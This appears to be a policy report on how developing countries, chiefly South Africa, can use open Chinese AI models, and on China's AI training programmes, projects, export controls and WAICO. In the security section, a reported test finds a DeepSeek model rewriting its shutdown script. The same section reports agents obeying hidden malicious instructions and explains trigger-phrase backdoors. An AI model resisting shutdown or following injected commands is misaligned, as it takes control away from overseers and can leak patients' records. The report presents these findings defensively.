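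China takes over the BRICS chair in 2027 and will host the next summit. As chair, it will organise the meetings and lead the drafting of the next declaration. That gives it a good opportunity to include the community and WAICO, but it will still need India's agreement.

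## What can a country do with an open Chinese AI model?

Most of the work and expense of using an open-weight model comes after the download, when engineers have to run the model, adapt it and turn it into a public service.

Suppose a provincial health department in South Africa wants an AI assistant that lets nurses type questions in isiZulu or English and get answers drawn from the official treatment guidelines. A real department would have to go through the same steps as this imaginary one.

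### Picking a model and reading its licence

Developers can build on dozens of language models. Openness and how well a model does the job are among the first things they consider, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). "Open" covers many different arrangements, so the department has to read the licence of the exact version it wants.

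The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its downloadable models mainly under the MIT licence, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews. This licence lets anyone use, change and sell the model if they keep the copyright notice. It also excludes any warranty, so if a health department builds an assistant on the model and it gives a nurse the wrong dose, the department will almost certainly have no claim against DeepSeek. Other developers' licences can be stricter, for example by requiring credit or limiting large commercial users.

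A small team also benefits from choosing a popular model, because other people will have written the manuals, fixed the bugs and published smaller versions. Chinese models are among the most popular. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, counted more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. No other family of models on the site had as many. MP-IDSA cites a December 2025 Stanford study which found that Chinese open-weight models had overtaken American ones in total downloads.

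Both counts are worldwide, and neither is a good measure of how many Africans use Chinese models. One download can serve a whole country, while an automated system may download the same file hundreds of times. People who use a Chinese chatbot on their phones don't download any weights. Many derivatives are just compressed copies. The figures are better evidence that developers like to build on Chinese models than that the public relies on them.

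Some governments outside China are already building on open Chinese models. Singapore and Malaysia have chosen Chinese models for sovereign AI projects, meaning systems that a country can run and control itself, according to uptospeed (2026), a news digest that draws on MIT Technology Review.

### How much memory the model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all the model's parameters in fast memory. If a model has 32 billion parameters stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, they take up 64 gigabytes (GB). Engineers can round each parameter to 4 bits, a process called quantisation, which cuts the total to 16 GB. Rounding loses some accuracy, and the loss may be greater in a language that the model already handles badly.

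| Parameters | Bits each | Memory for the weights | Hardware that would hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 | 4 GB | A good laptop |
| 32 billion | 4 | 16 GB | A desktop with one 24 GB or 32 GB graphics card |
| 32 billion | 16 | 64 GB | One 80 GB data-centre chip |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | A server with eight 80 GB chips |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1,000 GB, or 1 terabyte (TB) | A server with eight 141 GB chips |

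The machine also needs working memory for each conversation. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and store some numbers for every token so far. For example, if a 32-billion-parameter model has 64 layers, and each layer stores two sets of 8 × 128 numbers per token at 2 bytes a number, the model needs 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, or about a quarter of a megabyte, per token. The assistant would need about 10.5 GB of working memory for ten nurses using it at once, each with 4,000 tokens of questions and guidelines. With 16 GB of weights, the total is about 26.5 GB, which is too much for a 24 GB card but fits on a 32 GB one.

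So the department could serve one clinic, and perhaps several, from a desktop computer. A trillion-parameter model needs a much larger machine, such as a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. Together the chips have 1,128 GB of memory, which leaves 128 GB for conversations once the 8-bit weights are loaded. A server of this kind can draw around 10 kilowatts. At full load for a year, it would use nearly 88,000 kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling, and it needs a reliable power supply. Models this large typically use only a small share of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster, but the server still has to hold all the parameters in memory because the next token may need different ones.

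China's most capable open models are at this end of the table. MP-IDSA describes Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, as the largest open model in the world. A country with only desktops can legally download such a model but can do almost nothing with it. Downloading 1 TB also takes about 22 hours on a 100-megabit connection, compared with about 20 minutes for 16 GB.

### Teaching it local guidelines and languages

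The cheapest way to adapt the model is to give it the right documents without retraining it, which engineers call retrieval. When a nurse asks a question, a search program finds the relevant pages of the guidelines and adds them to the question before the model answers. If the health ministry changes a dose, the department only has to replace a page. Nurses can also check the answer against the retrieved pages.

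If a model writes poor isiZulu, retrieval won't help much. The department would need to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the department's own examples. Adjusting every parameter with the usual methods takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or about 512 GB for the 32-billion-parameter model, eight times what it takes to run the same model at 16 bits.

Low-rank adaptation makes this affordable by freezing the original parameters and training a small add-on. Much of a model consists of large square grids of parameters. A grid with 5,120 rows and columns contains about 26 million parameters, while an add-on of two strips, each 5,120 by 16, contains about 164,000, or 0.6 percent as many. If the frozen parameters are compressed to 4 bits each, the training can usually run on a single data-centre chip.

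Good examples are then the scarce resource. Somebody has to collect several thousand questions and answers in correct medical isiZulu, get permission to use them and remove patients' details. A Chinese developer can't download these either, so the department could use the data to bargain if a Chinese institute offered to help.

Language also affects the running cost. Models tend to break words into more tokens in languages that were rare in their training text. If a passage in isiZulu takes twice as many tokens as the same passage in English, it needs twice the working memory, and a supplier that charges by the token will charge twice as much.

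### Running it locally or paying for access

Instead of buying hardware, the department could pay a company to run the model. It would then send questions to the model over the internet through an API, which lets one program use another. Luong found that Chinese developers charge far less for their best products than foreign competitors do. These low prices make Chinese AI more attractive but weaken the financial case for running it locally.

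The department breaks even when its yearly costs equal what a host would charge for the same number of tokens. The figures below are round numbers assumed for illustration, because prices differ between suppliers and change often.

- **Large model:** a $400,000 server that lasts four years costs $100,000 a year. Electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $13,000, and staff and cooling perhaps $60,000, for a total of $173,000. If a host charges $1 per million tokens, the department breaks even at 173 billion tokens a year. At 3,000 tokens per question, that is about 58 million questions, or nearly 160,000 a day.
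- **Small model:** a $6,000 desktop costs $1,500 a year over four years, plus about $800 for electricity. If a host charges 20 cents per million tokens, the department breaks even at 11.5 billion tokens, or about 10,500 questions a day, before it pays anyone to look after the machine.

Few provincial services would be that busy, so on these assumptions saving money is not a good reason for the department to run its own model. It might still do so to keep patients' questions inside the building or so that the service works when the internet is down.

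Open weights also let the department choose who hosts the model, which closed models don't. Any company with the hardware can host it if the licence allows, so the department could rent the same Chinese model from a data centre in Johannesburg or Frankfurt. If the host raised its prices, the department could move the model and its isiZulu add-on to another one.

### Testing the answers

The department needs its own test of whether the assistant is safe in isiZulu, because a developer's published scores won't show this. Nurses who speak isiZulu should write the questions in that language, since translated questions tend to keep English phrasing. Clinicians should mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Asking the same questions in English would show whether mistakes come from the model's isiZulu or its medical knowledge.

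The test has to be fairly large. If clinicians check 300 answers and find no dangerous ones, the rate could still be as high as 1 percent (a standard rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of answers checked). At 10,000 questions a day, that would mean up to 100 dangerous answers. The department would therefore want nurses to treat the assistant as a way to find the right page, at least at first.

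**Political censorship** needs a separate test. uptospeed quotes MIT Technology Review as reporting that Chinese models reflect China's content rules, and that developers train them to avoid answers that conflict with government policy. Training changes the weights, so a copy run in Durban keeps this tendency, though it bypasses any extra filter on the developer's website.

A nurse asking about tuberculosis will probably never notice any political censorship in a Chinese model, but a history teacher, a journalist, or a foreign ministry that uses it to summarise news about Taiwan might. Those users should ask a Chinese model and a non-Chinese one the same sensitive questions, in every language they plan to use, and check the answers for missing facts as well as refusals. If the Chinese model does badly, they can try to correct it with fine-tuning, which its open weights allow, or use another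 model for that job.

**Security** is a bigger worry when a model runs an agent, a program that uses the model to carry out tasks such as reading email or running software. In September 2025 the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested agents built on DeepSeek's models. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading American models, according to an article reposted on longform.social.

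NIST belongs to a government that competes with China, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. A ratio also doesn't show how often the attacks worked. But any agent is vulnerable to following a command that someone has hidden in a document. Such a command could do little more than spoil an answer if the nurses' assistant can only read guidelines, but it could leak patient records if the department lets the assistant open them and send email.

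*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports a more recent test by Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China. In November 2026, Concordia found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 40 percent of cases without the provider's safeguards and in 12 percent with them. Those safeguards are filters that the provider runs around the model, so a department that downloads the weights doesn't get them and has to build its own.

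### Risks in the weights and risks in a Chinese service

The risks of using Chinese AI depend on how a country uses it. If a health department sends questions to a service in China, the company running it can store what nurses type, and the Chinese authorities can demand that data. The company can also change the model overnight, raise the price or cut off the department's access.

Running the weights locally avoids all of that. Weights are numbers and can't send anything to Beijing by themselves. The software packaged with them could, so the department should use a file format that can't contain programs, read any extra code before running it, and block any outside connections the machine doesn't need.

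Bias, poor isiZulu and a tendency to obey hidden commands are in the model's weights, so they remain wherever it runs. The same would be true of a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that a developer, or someone who tampered with the training data, has set to appear only after a certain phrase. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the phrase. The best protection is to limit the data and systems the model can access.

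The department could also be using a Chinese model without knowing it. Models reach organisations inside office assistants, online software and modified versions of other models, often several steps removed from the original. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, is quoted in the article on longform.social as saying that ordinary supplier checks don't track which earlier models a model was built from. A purchasing rule that makes suppliers name the underlying model, whatever its country of origin, would help the department find out what it is using.

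Local weights take more effort to update. A downloaded model doesn't change after the department tests it, which is good for safety, but it gradually falls behind newer models. Each new version must be tested again, and the isiZulu add-on will usually need retraining because it works only with the model it was trained for.

### What the developer keeps

Even a generous licence doesn't give the user the training data. Without that data, the department can't find out how much isiZulu the model learned from, whether its developer had the right to use the text, or whether the model had already seen the questions in a public test. The department also couldn't rebuild the model from scratch, even if it had the money.

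Under the EU's AI Act, as Stan explains, a general-purpose model counts as free and open source if its developer publishes the weights, other parameters and architecture under a licence that allows use and modification. Developers of these models are exempt from some documentation requirements, unless the model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". They don't have to release the training data, but they must publish a summary of it. South Africans can read these summaries too, and they may be the easiest way to learn something about a Chinese model's sources.

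The department must find its own computing power, and it has no promise that the developer will publish the next model. This became a practical concern in 2026, because the Chinese government began to consider whether developers should be free to publish their models.

### Is Beijing restricting its open models?

Chinese officials had been privately discussing limits on overseas access to Chinese AI models with companies since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The commerce ministry led the talks, which involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models. The Straits Times reported in July, in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), that officials were worried partly by powerful American models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Officials also discussed harsher penalties for stealing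 AI technology.

They had not yet decided anything, and any limits might have applied only to future models. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* reports that a panel of Chinese legal scholars suggested a simple filing for basic tools, security reviews for stronger ones, and a ban on exporting the most sensitive models.

Ten days after the first reports, Xi told the Shanghai conference that countries should encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagreed with observers who thought this settled the matter, pointing out that the second of Xi's four points in the same speech was about security and control. Chinese leaders have paired development with security for years, and Webster argued that they had not yet decided how to balance the two for open models. Beijing was still undecided when Xi addressed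 BRICS in September, as Stan noted in a headline that day.

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry that negotiates with South Africa proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those whose export China bans or restricts. The draft would ban the export of AI that generates malicious code and restrict the export of AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities. It is much milder than the July reports had suggested. In answers to journalists that Xinhua published, the commerce ministry's spokesperson explained how the ministry would treat the different ways of using a Chinese model abroad.

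| How a foreign user gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Downloads weights that are already public | No control |
| Waits for a developer to release new weights openly | Developer gets a near-automatic licence |
| Uses an app, website or API, or a light version on a local device | Not an export of the model |
| Has a restricted model installed on servers abroad | An export that needs a licence, with easier terms for lower-risk cases such as a Chinese company's own overseas cloud |

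The spokesperson also promised "more convenience and support" for exports that WAICO members need for training, sharing technology and writing rules. South Africa may therefore get better terms than India, but the spokesperson did not specify them.

Little would change for the health department. It could still download today's models, and the controls would not cover a desktop version. The rules could matter more if the department asked a Chinese company to install a restricted model on a South African server, because Beijing would then have a say in whether the project went ahead. Access through an API, which leaves the model with the Chinese company, would need no licence.

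AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry took comments until 15 November, but companies had to start registering certain transfers at once. Companies have to name the recipient, the country and the intended use. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, which said that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them abroad. That same day, EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that people could download Z.ai's latest model.

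Chinese companies kept publishing open models after the draft appeared, but it is unclear whether they will be able to publish stronger ones. A model that is very good at programming is likely to be good at finding vulnerabilities too, and perhaps at writing malicious code. If officials read the ban broadly, it could cover a general-purpose model, and they could stop granting even a near-automatic licence.

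Developers may also hold models back themselves. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy under which it will approve online use and the release of weights separately. It said it would stay with open weights, but customers may no longer be able to download every model they can use on its website. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest open model already available and with the leading closed ones. The first comparison presumably shows how much danger a release would add.

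Gradient Flow advised in July against assuming that every future model would be open, and that advice still seems right. The health department can protect itself cheaply by keeping its own copy of the weights and the licence, and by storing its guidelines, isiZulu examples and test questions separately from the model. If the next Chinese model is closed, the department can keep using the old one while it tests a replacement from elsewhere.

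## What training, computing power and projects has China supplied?

In July 2026, two months before the talks in Shanghai and New Delhi, Xi made three promises with numerical targets to developing countries. Over the next five years, China would provide 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, develop six regional centres for AI applications, and let 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system. The Chinese foreign ministry's official account, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), lists no chips, data centres or computing time among the promises. China has so far supplied mostly short courses and projects by Chinese companies, many of which predate the promises.

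### The 5,000 training places

The promised 5,000 places work out at 1,000 a year. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, has more than 130 members, so an even split would give each seven or eight places a year. That could help a small government department with no AI expertise, but it would do little for a national shortage of technicians. The ministry's text refers to "opportunities in AI training and seminar programs", so attending a two-week seminar presumably counts as one of the 5,000 places.

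Xi did not say who could apply, who would pay for flights and hotels, what the courses would teach or how China would judge the results. Earlier courses offer some clues. In November 2023 China's commerce ministry ran a 14-day *Seminar on Artificial Intelligence and Its Business Application* in English for 30 officials from Belt and Road countries. The course, from the Academy for International Business Officials, was open to directors under 50 and division heads under 45. Officials at that level might write rules or approve purchases, but engineers would have to fine-tune a model. A month earlier, Nanjing University of Information Science and Technology had hosted another 14-day seminar for the same ministry, on AI in industry.

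China's science ministry hosted the most recent course with published numbers, which ran for 15 days in Shanghai in April 2026. It had 21 participants from 12 developing countries, including Ethiopia and Gambia, according to CGAIG (2026), a centre at Fudan University that supported the course. With 21 to 30 people on each course, China would need to run 33 to 48 courses a year to keep Xi's promise. This looks achievable because several ministries already run them.

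Africa may not be China's first priority for AI training. The Belt and Road News Network, a Chinese state media site, reports that China has expanded its AI training in 2026 for South-East Asian, Central Asian and Arab countries. MP-IDSA cites a Chinese report that more than 30 African trainees were in Hangzhou in August. No running total was public by early December, so outsiders can't tell how many of the first year's places China has filled.

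Some courses also bring officials together with companies that might sell to them. The Wuhan Research Institute of Posts and Telecommunications' *Seminar on ICT-Driven Digital Economy Transformation for Developing Countries* includes visits to a telecoms equipment factory, a cloud company that sells "digital government" systems and a medical technology company. Staff from FiberHome, a telecoms manufacturer, are among the lecturers. Each participant has to prepare a presentation on their country and its digital economy. Officials can learn a lot from seeing working systems, but the companies also get to hear what the officials' countries lack.

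### A South African official's 20 days in China

Dipuo Mazibuko, a deputy director in South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies, attended a 20-day BRICS course on AI technology and governance in three Chinese cities in September 2024. A photograph in Asia News Network's *AI offers fresh potential for BRICS cooperation* (2024) shows participants visiting the robot section of an industrial exhibition in Xiamen.

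The trip was Mazibuko's first abroad. *AI offers fresh potential for group's cooperation* (Zhou, 2024), an article in the state-run China Daily, reports that she came home with a better sense of why AI cooperation with China and the rest of BRICS matters. This is a change in her view of cooperation and doesn't show what she learned to do. Mazibuko works in evaluation, so she would be well placed to say whether the course improved her department's work.

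A BRICS innovation centre in Xiamen, known as BPIC, organised the course. The Fujian provincial government (2025) reports that the course had 30 participants from 16 countries. BRICS has never had that many full members, so the centre must have accepted people from outside the group. Participants in a similar course the year before had to submit a medical form and pay for any treatment they needed in China, according to BPIC's *Prospectus of the 2023 BRICS Excellence Training Workshop* (2023). Those who completed that course received a certificate.

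The Fujian government also reports that BPIC has held more than 80 online and in-person sessions, with over 3 million "instances of participation" from more than 100 countries. That averages about 37,500 per session, so nearly all participation must have been online. The total counts anyone who attended twice as two instances. More useful measures would be whether officials could assess an AI system better after the course, and whether they were still in government a year later.

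A month after Mazibuko's course, Xi told the BRICS summit in Kazan, Russia, that China would set up ten digital education centres in member countries by 2029. China would also train 1,000 local education administrators, teachers and students, Pretoria News (2024) reported. The centres could reach people who can't spend three weeks in China.

### The regional centres

China has promised to set up centres for AI applications with six groups: the African Union, BRICS, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Arab League, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic group led by China and Russia. At least one of these promises is partly old, because China and ASEAN had already set up such a centre in 2025, according to MP-IDSA.

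Xi gave no host city, budget or opening date for the African Union's centre, and he didn't say what any of the six centres would do. A centre that employs engineers to adapt models for African clinics would be much more useful than a showroom for Chinese products. South Africa belongs to both the African Union and BRICS, so it might be able to use two of the six centres, as well as the national talent centre it has been discussing with Beijing since November.

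BRICS already has one Chinese-led AI centre, the China-BRICS Artificial Intelligence Development and Cooperation Center. By July 2025, most of its output was for companies that want to expand abroad. According to China Daily's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025), it had launched a committee of businesses, a guide for AI companies entering foreign markets, and an AI agent called Navigator. Navigator advises companies on foreign markets and is supported by a database of AI policies, taxes and trade-zone rules in more than 30 countries.

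Wei Kai, who directs AI research at a Chinese government institute that works on the project, said the aim was to help BRICS companies expand abroad. Navigator might help a South African start-up sell software in Brazil, but Chinese companies probably gain the most because they have far more AI to export. The guide and the agent don't train civil servants or isiZulu language models. It isn't clear whether the BRICS centre that Xi promised in 2026 will be a new institution or an extension of this one.

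### Huawei's rail monitoring in South Africa

Chinese state media often cite a security system on South Africa's railways as an example of what Chinese AI can do. The Passenger Rail Agency of South Africa (PRASA), a state-owned company, began installing the system with Huawei in late 2022. An optical fibre along the boundary of a site picks up vibrations, such as those from someone digging. Software then checks nearby cameras, and an AI program tries to rule out false alarms. If the program confirms an intrusion, staff at a control centre look at the footage and decide whether to send someone.

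Railway Gazette International reports that six PRASA depots have the system. One fibre unit can cover up to 20 kilometres and locate a disturbance to within two metres, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *South Africa's railways steadily chug into the AI era* (2025).

The same article reports that security incidents along the railways have fallen by 80 percent since PRASA installed the system, and that manual inspections have become 50 percent more efficient. It gives no source, starting figure or period for either claim, and Huawei supplied its photographs. A year later, Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) said only that the system was helping to reduce incidents and improve inspections.

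PRASA's own count of security incidents has fallen by nearly three-quarters, but most of the drop may have nothing to do with Huawei. Creamer Media's *On-the-mend PRASA reports jump in passenger numbers; secures unqualified audit* gives the totals as 3,387 in 2020/21, 898 in 2023/24 and 897 in 2024/25. The count covers the whole network, not just the six depots, and it starts well before the first installation, when vandals were stripping lines during the pandemic. In the latest year, with the system running, the number barely changed. Incidents at the six depots may have fallen by 80 percent, but PRASA would have to publish separate figures for them to show it.

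The national rail regulator, which is independent of PRASA and Huawei, recorded 5,710 security incidents in 2025/26. This was 34 percent fewer than three years earlier, allAfrica reports, and thefts of railway property fell by 10 percent. The regulator counts incidents across the country's rail operators, so its total isn't comparable with PRASA's and doesn't show what happened at individual depots. But crime on South Africa's railways as a whole has fallen by much less than 80 percent over roughly the period in which PRASA has used the system.

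PRASA's managers vouch for the system. Raymond Maseko, who runs the agency's Western Cape region, told Railway Gazette International that thieves had taken all of its roughly 620 kilometres of overhead wire, and that PRASA was working with Huawei so that it would never lose the replacements. Ngonyama, PRASA's chief information officer, writes in *Be Moved*, an article on Huawei's website, that the system "solved" the problem of theft, but gives no figures.

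The transport minister, Barbara Creecy, was more careful. According to Protection Web's *Smart solutions secures PRASA infrastructure*, she told a conference in Johannesburg that detecting people digging around depots let PRASA act before they could steal cables. Her remarks describe the system's purpose well, and a customer's recommendation is worth more than a supplier's, but they don't show how many thefts the system has prevented.

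Passenger numbers in Durban also cast doubt on the word "solved". PRASA's ridership there fell by 41 percent in 2025/26, to about 33,000 a day. A PRASA spokesperson blamed the difficulty of repairing damaged and vandalised equipment, allAfrica reports. Huawei had planned to extend its system to the Durban area, but it isn't clear whether it had done so by then. The fall is therefore evidence that PRASA still has a serious problem with vandalism, but not that Huawei's system fails.

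The effect of Huawei's system will become even harder to isolate because PRASA is adding other protection. It is building 3.5-metre concrete walls, fences and secure gates along 58 kilometres of railway near Pretoria, for about R1.04 billion. SAnews' *PRASA restores Gauteng passenger rail services* (2026) reports that the work was about half finished in October. Creecy said new electrical installations also contain less copper, which makes them less attractive to thieves.

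Huawei and PRASA have also built an assistant for maintenance staff. Engineers at a Johannesburg depot ask questions, and a DeepSeek model answers from PRASA's manuals and reports. Xinhua Silk Road reports that the assistant saves employees an average of 1.5 hours of searching a day, and that PRASA hopes to cut operating costs by at least 30 percent when it expands the system. Only state media has reported the time saving, without explaining how it was measured.

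### Weather warnings and a power company in Brazil

MAZU is the only project in Xi's July promises with a target number of countries, which is 30. The China Meteorological Administration developed it to warn people of extreme weather. Xinhua names Pakistan, Ethiopia, Mongolia and Djibouti as countries that already have it, but does not say whether they count towards the 30.

The agency reports that MAZU has strengthened warnings and reduced the damage from extreme weather in these countries, again with no figures. Only state media makes this claim, but Ethiopia's weather service could easily check it by recording how often MAZU's warnings were wrong and how much notice they gave of storms and floods. If MAZU did better than the existing warnings, Beijing would have a much stronger example than the railway.

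State Grid Corporation of China uses its own AI model, Bright Power, to help patrol power lines in Brazil's forests and mountains. Xinhua reports that this has made the work safer and more reliable, but cites no Brazilian regulator or independent engineer. State Grid installed the model at its own Brazilian subsidiary, so the supplier and the customer are effectively the same company. Brazilian households may have fewer power cuts, but the project is weak evidence that China is passing on AI skills or technology to Brazil.

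### How much computing power can China spare?

China has little AI computing power to give away. In Epoch AI's November comparison, Huawei's Horinger site, one of China's largest data centres, has only about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in the United States. China has plenty of electricity but is short of chips, and Huawei's best ones need more electricity than Nvidia's to do the same work. This could matter more to African buyers than to Chinese ones, because many African grids are already short of power.

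China could still make a noticeable difference to a small country's public services with a few hundred chips, because running a model takes much less hardware than training one, though it hasn't promised any. Chinese companies also sell "AI-in-a-box" products for places with limited computing power, according to *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (Thibaut, 2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank.

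| How China could supply computing power | Advantage for the buyer | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Sell Huawei chips | The country owns the machines | China has few to spare, and they need more electricity |
| Offer cloud services from data centres in China | No need to buy chips or find the power to run them | Data leaves the country, and Chinese customers want the same machines |
| Offer Chinese cloud services from a data centre in the buyer's region | Data can stay nearby | A US licence may be necessary if the centre uses American chips |
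| Sell a small machine with a model already installed | Works with a poor internet connection | Can run only smaller models |

Chinese AI companies had been using Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, so they did not have to import them. Since 19 November 2026, however, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. A data centre in Johannesburg might therefore need a US licence to host a large Chinese cloud service on Nvidia chips. The rule seems not to apply to a South African company that runs an open Chinese model on the same chips for South African customers, because no Chinese company is using the computing power.

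The rule could also slow the supply of Chinese models. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips overseas. Developing countries would then wait longer for new open models, even if Beijing put no limits on releasing them.

With chips this scarce, the BRICS cloud platform that Xi proposed in September would probably have to start small or use machines that other members supply.

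### How a contract can tie a buyer to one supplier

The Digital Silk Road is the part of China's Belt and Road Initiative that covers telecoms, data centres, cloud services and other digital technology abroad. Thibaut argues that Chinese companies increasingly sell these as a bundle. A government that has bought a company's network has a reason to buy its cloud service too, because the two are likely to work well together. Each extra purchase makes it more expensive to change supplier later.

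Ngonyama writes that PRASA's dealings with Huawei began in 2013 with a radio system for trains, and that PRASA's plan has three stages: broadband, cloud and "intelligent" services. The agency now has Huawei's perimeter system, and its DeepSeek assistant runs on Huawei's cloud. According to Xinhua Silk Road, the two are also working on an operations centre that would combine data on train movements, tickets, security and emergencies. Replacing Huawei as the supplier of all these systems would be much harder than replacing it as the supplier of the radios, though PRASA may have had good reasons for each choice, and the terms of its contracts aren't public.

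The rail project's history is another reason to doubt that it belongs in the same category as Xi's promises. PRASA was a Huawei customer two years before Chinese planners first described a Digital Silk Road. Thibaut notes that officials and companies sometimes apply that label to existing commercial projects.

A supplier can charge more than its rivals when switching is expensive. Suppose a railway pays $1 million a year for a monitoring system that it needs for three more years, and a rival offers the same service for $800,000. Switching would save $600,000 over that period but cost $900,000 for new equipment, data transfer and staff training, so the railway stays. Its current supplier could charge up to $300,000 a year more than the rival before the railway had a financial reason to leave. If the railway also had to change its control-centre software and cloud storage, and switching cost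 $3 million, the supplier could charge up to $1 million a year more than the rival.

Maintenance can have the same effect without any unfair clause in the contract. Staff learn one company's software, spare parts fit only its equipment, and the warranty may lapse if another company makes repairs. An AI system also needs regular updates, since a camera program that works well in summer may give false alarms in heavy winter rain. If only the supplier can retrain the program, the buyer has to keep paying the supplier to do it.

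A loan can limit a government's choice of suppliers before it has seen any bids. Thibaut describes deals that pair Chinese companies with China's policy banks, state-owned banks that lend to support government aims. Such loans often require the borrower to buy from the lender's country. That can be a reasonable bargain for a government that can't borrow elsewhere, but a cheap loan may hide the high price of the system it pays for. Thibaut also warns about debt and opaque collateral, meaning that the public may not know which assets or revenues a government has pledged.

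Thibaut wrote the brief to advise democracies on competing with China, so it concentrates on the drawbacks of Chinese deals. American cloud companies also sell services that work best together, and customers can find it expensive to leave. By Thibaut's figures, Huawei had built about 70 percent of Africa's 4G networks by 2021, so the practical question for many African governments is how to add AI to Chinese-built networks they already depend on.

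A buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs. It can ask for a separate price for each part of a bundle, and for the right to export its data in a standard format and to hire another company for maintenance. PRASA's assistant should be one of the easier systems to move, because DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models and PRASA owns the manuals. But the move would be harder if Huawei owns much of the software around the model.

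## What is the World AI Cooperation Organization, and what could it decide?

By the end of July 2026, 37 countries, including South Africa, had signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Chinese government's description of WAICO's purposes includes no power to ban an AI model, inspect a developer or fine anyone. WAICO would therefore have to influence AI through standards, tests, courses and joint positions that governments adopt voluntarily.

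### From proposal to signing in a year

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join. The charter was still secret then.

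Xi promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in South Korea that November, but in May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment essay *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) still described the proposal as "light on logistical and administrative details". On 17 June, Chinese officials told a press conference in Beijing that they were stepping up preparations for the organization and welcomed all parties, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

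Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. Wang Yi signed for China. Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent ministers, and Russia sent a deputy head of its president's office, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Xi announced the new organisation at the conference the next day.

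### 29, 37 or 39 members?

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), bringing the total to 37. The fullest list of signatories is in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China.

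| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (SESEC counts Russia here) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo Republic, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
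| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

MP-IDSA's analysis gives 29 signatories at the start and 39 members later. It doesn't name the extra countries, so 39 is probably a mistake.

The list also shows that seven of the eleven BRICS members had signed before Xi invited the group to take part in September. They were Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa. Egypt, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had not signed.

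SESEC cites a Chinese science-exchange centre's estimate that the 37 countries have nearly half the world's land and people. About 1.4 billion of those people are in China. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes all 29 founders as countries of the Global South, though that label fits Belarus, Serbia and Russia poorly.

### South Africa's signature

South Africa calls itself a founding member, and it is one by the Chinese foreign ministry's definition, under which the 29 countries became founding members when they signed. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, also names South Africa among them in *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*.

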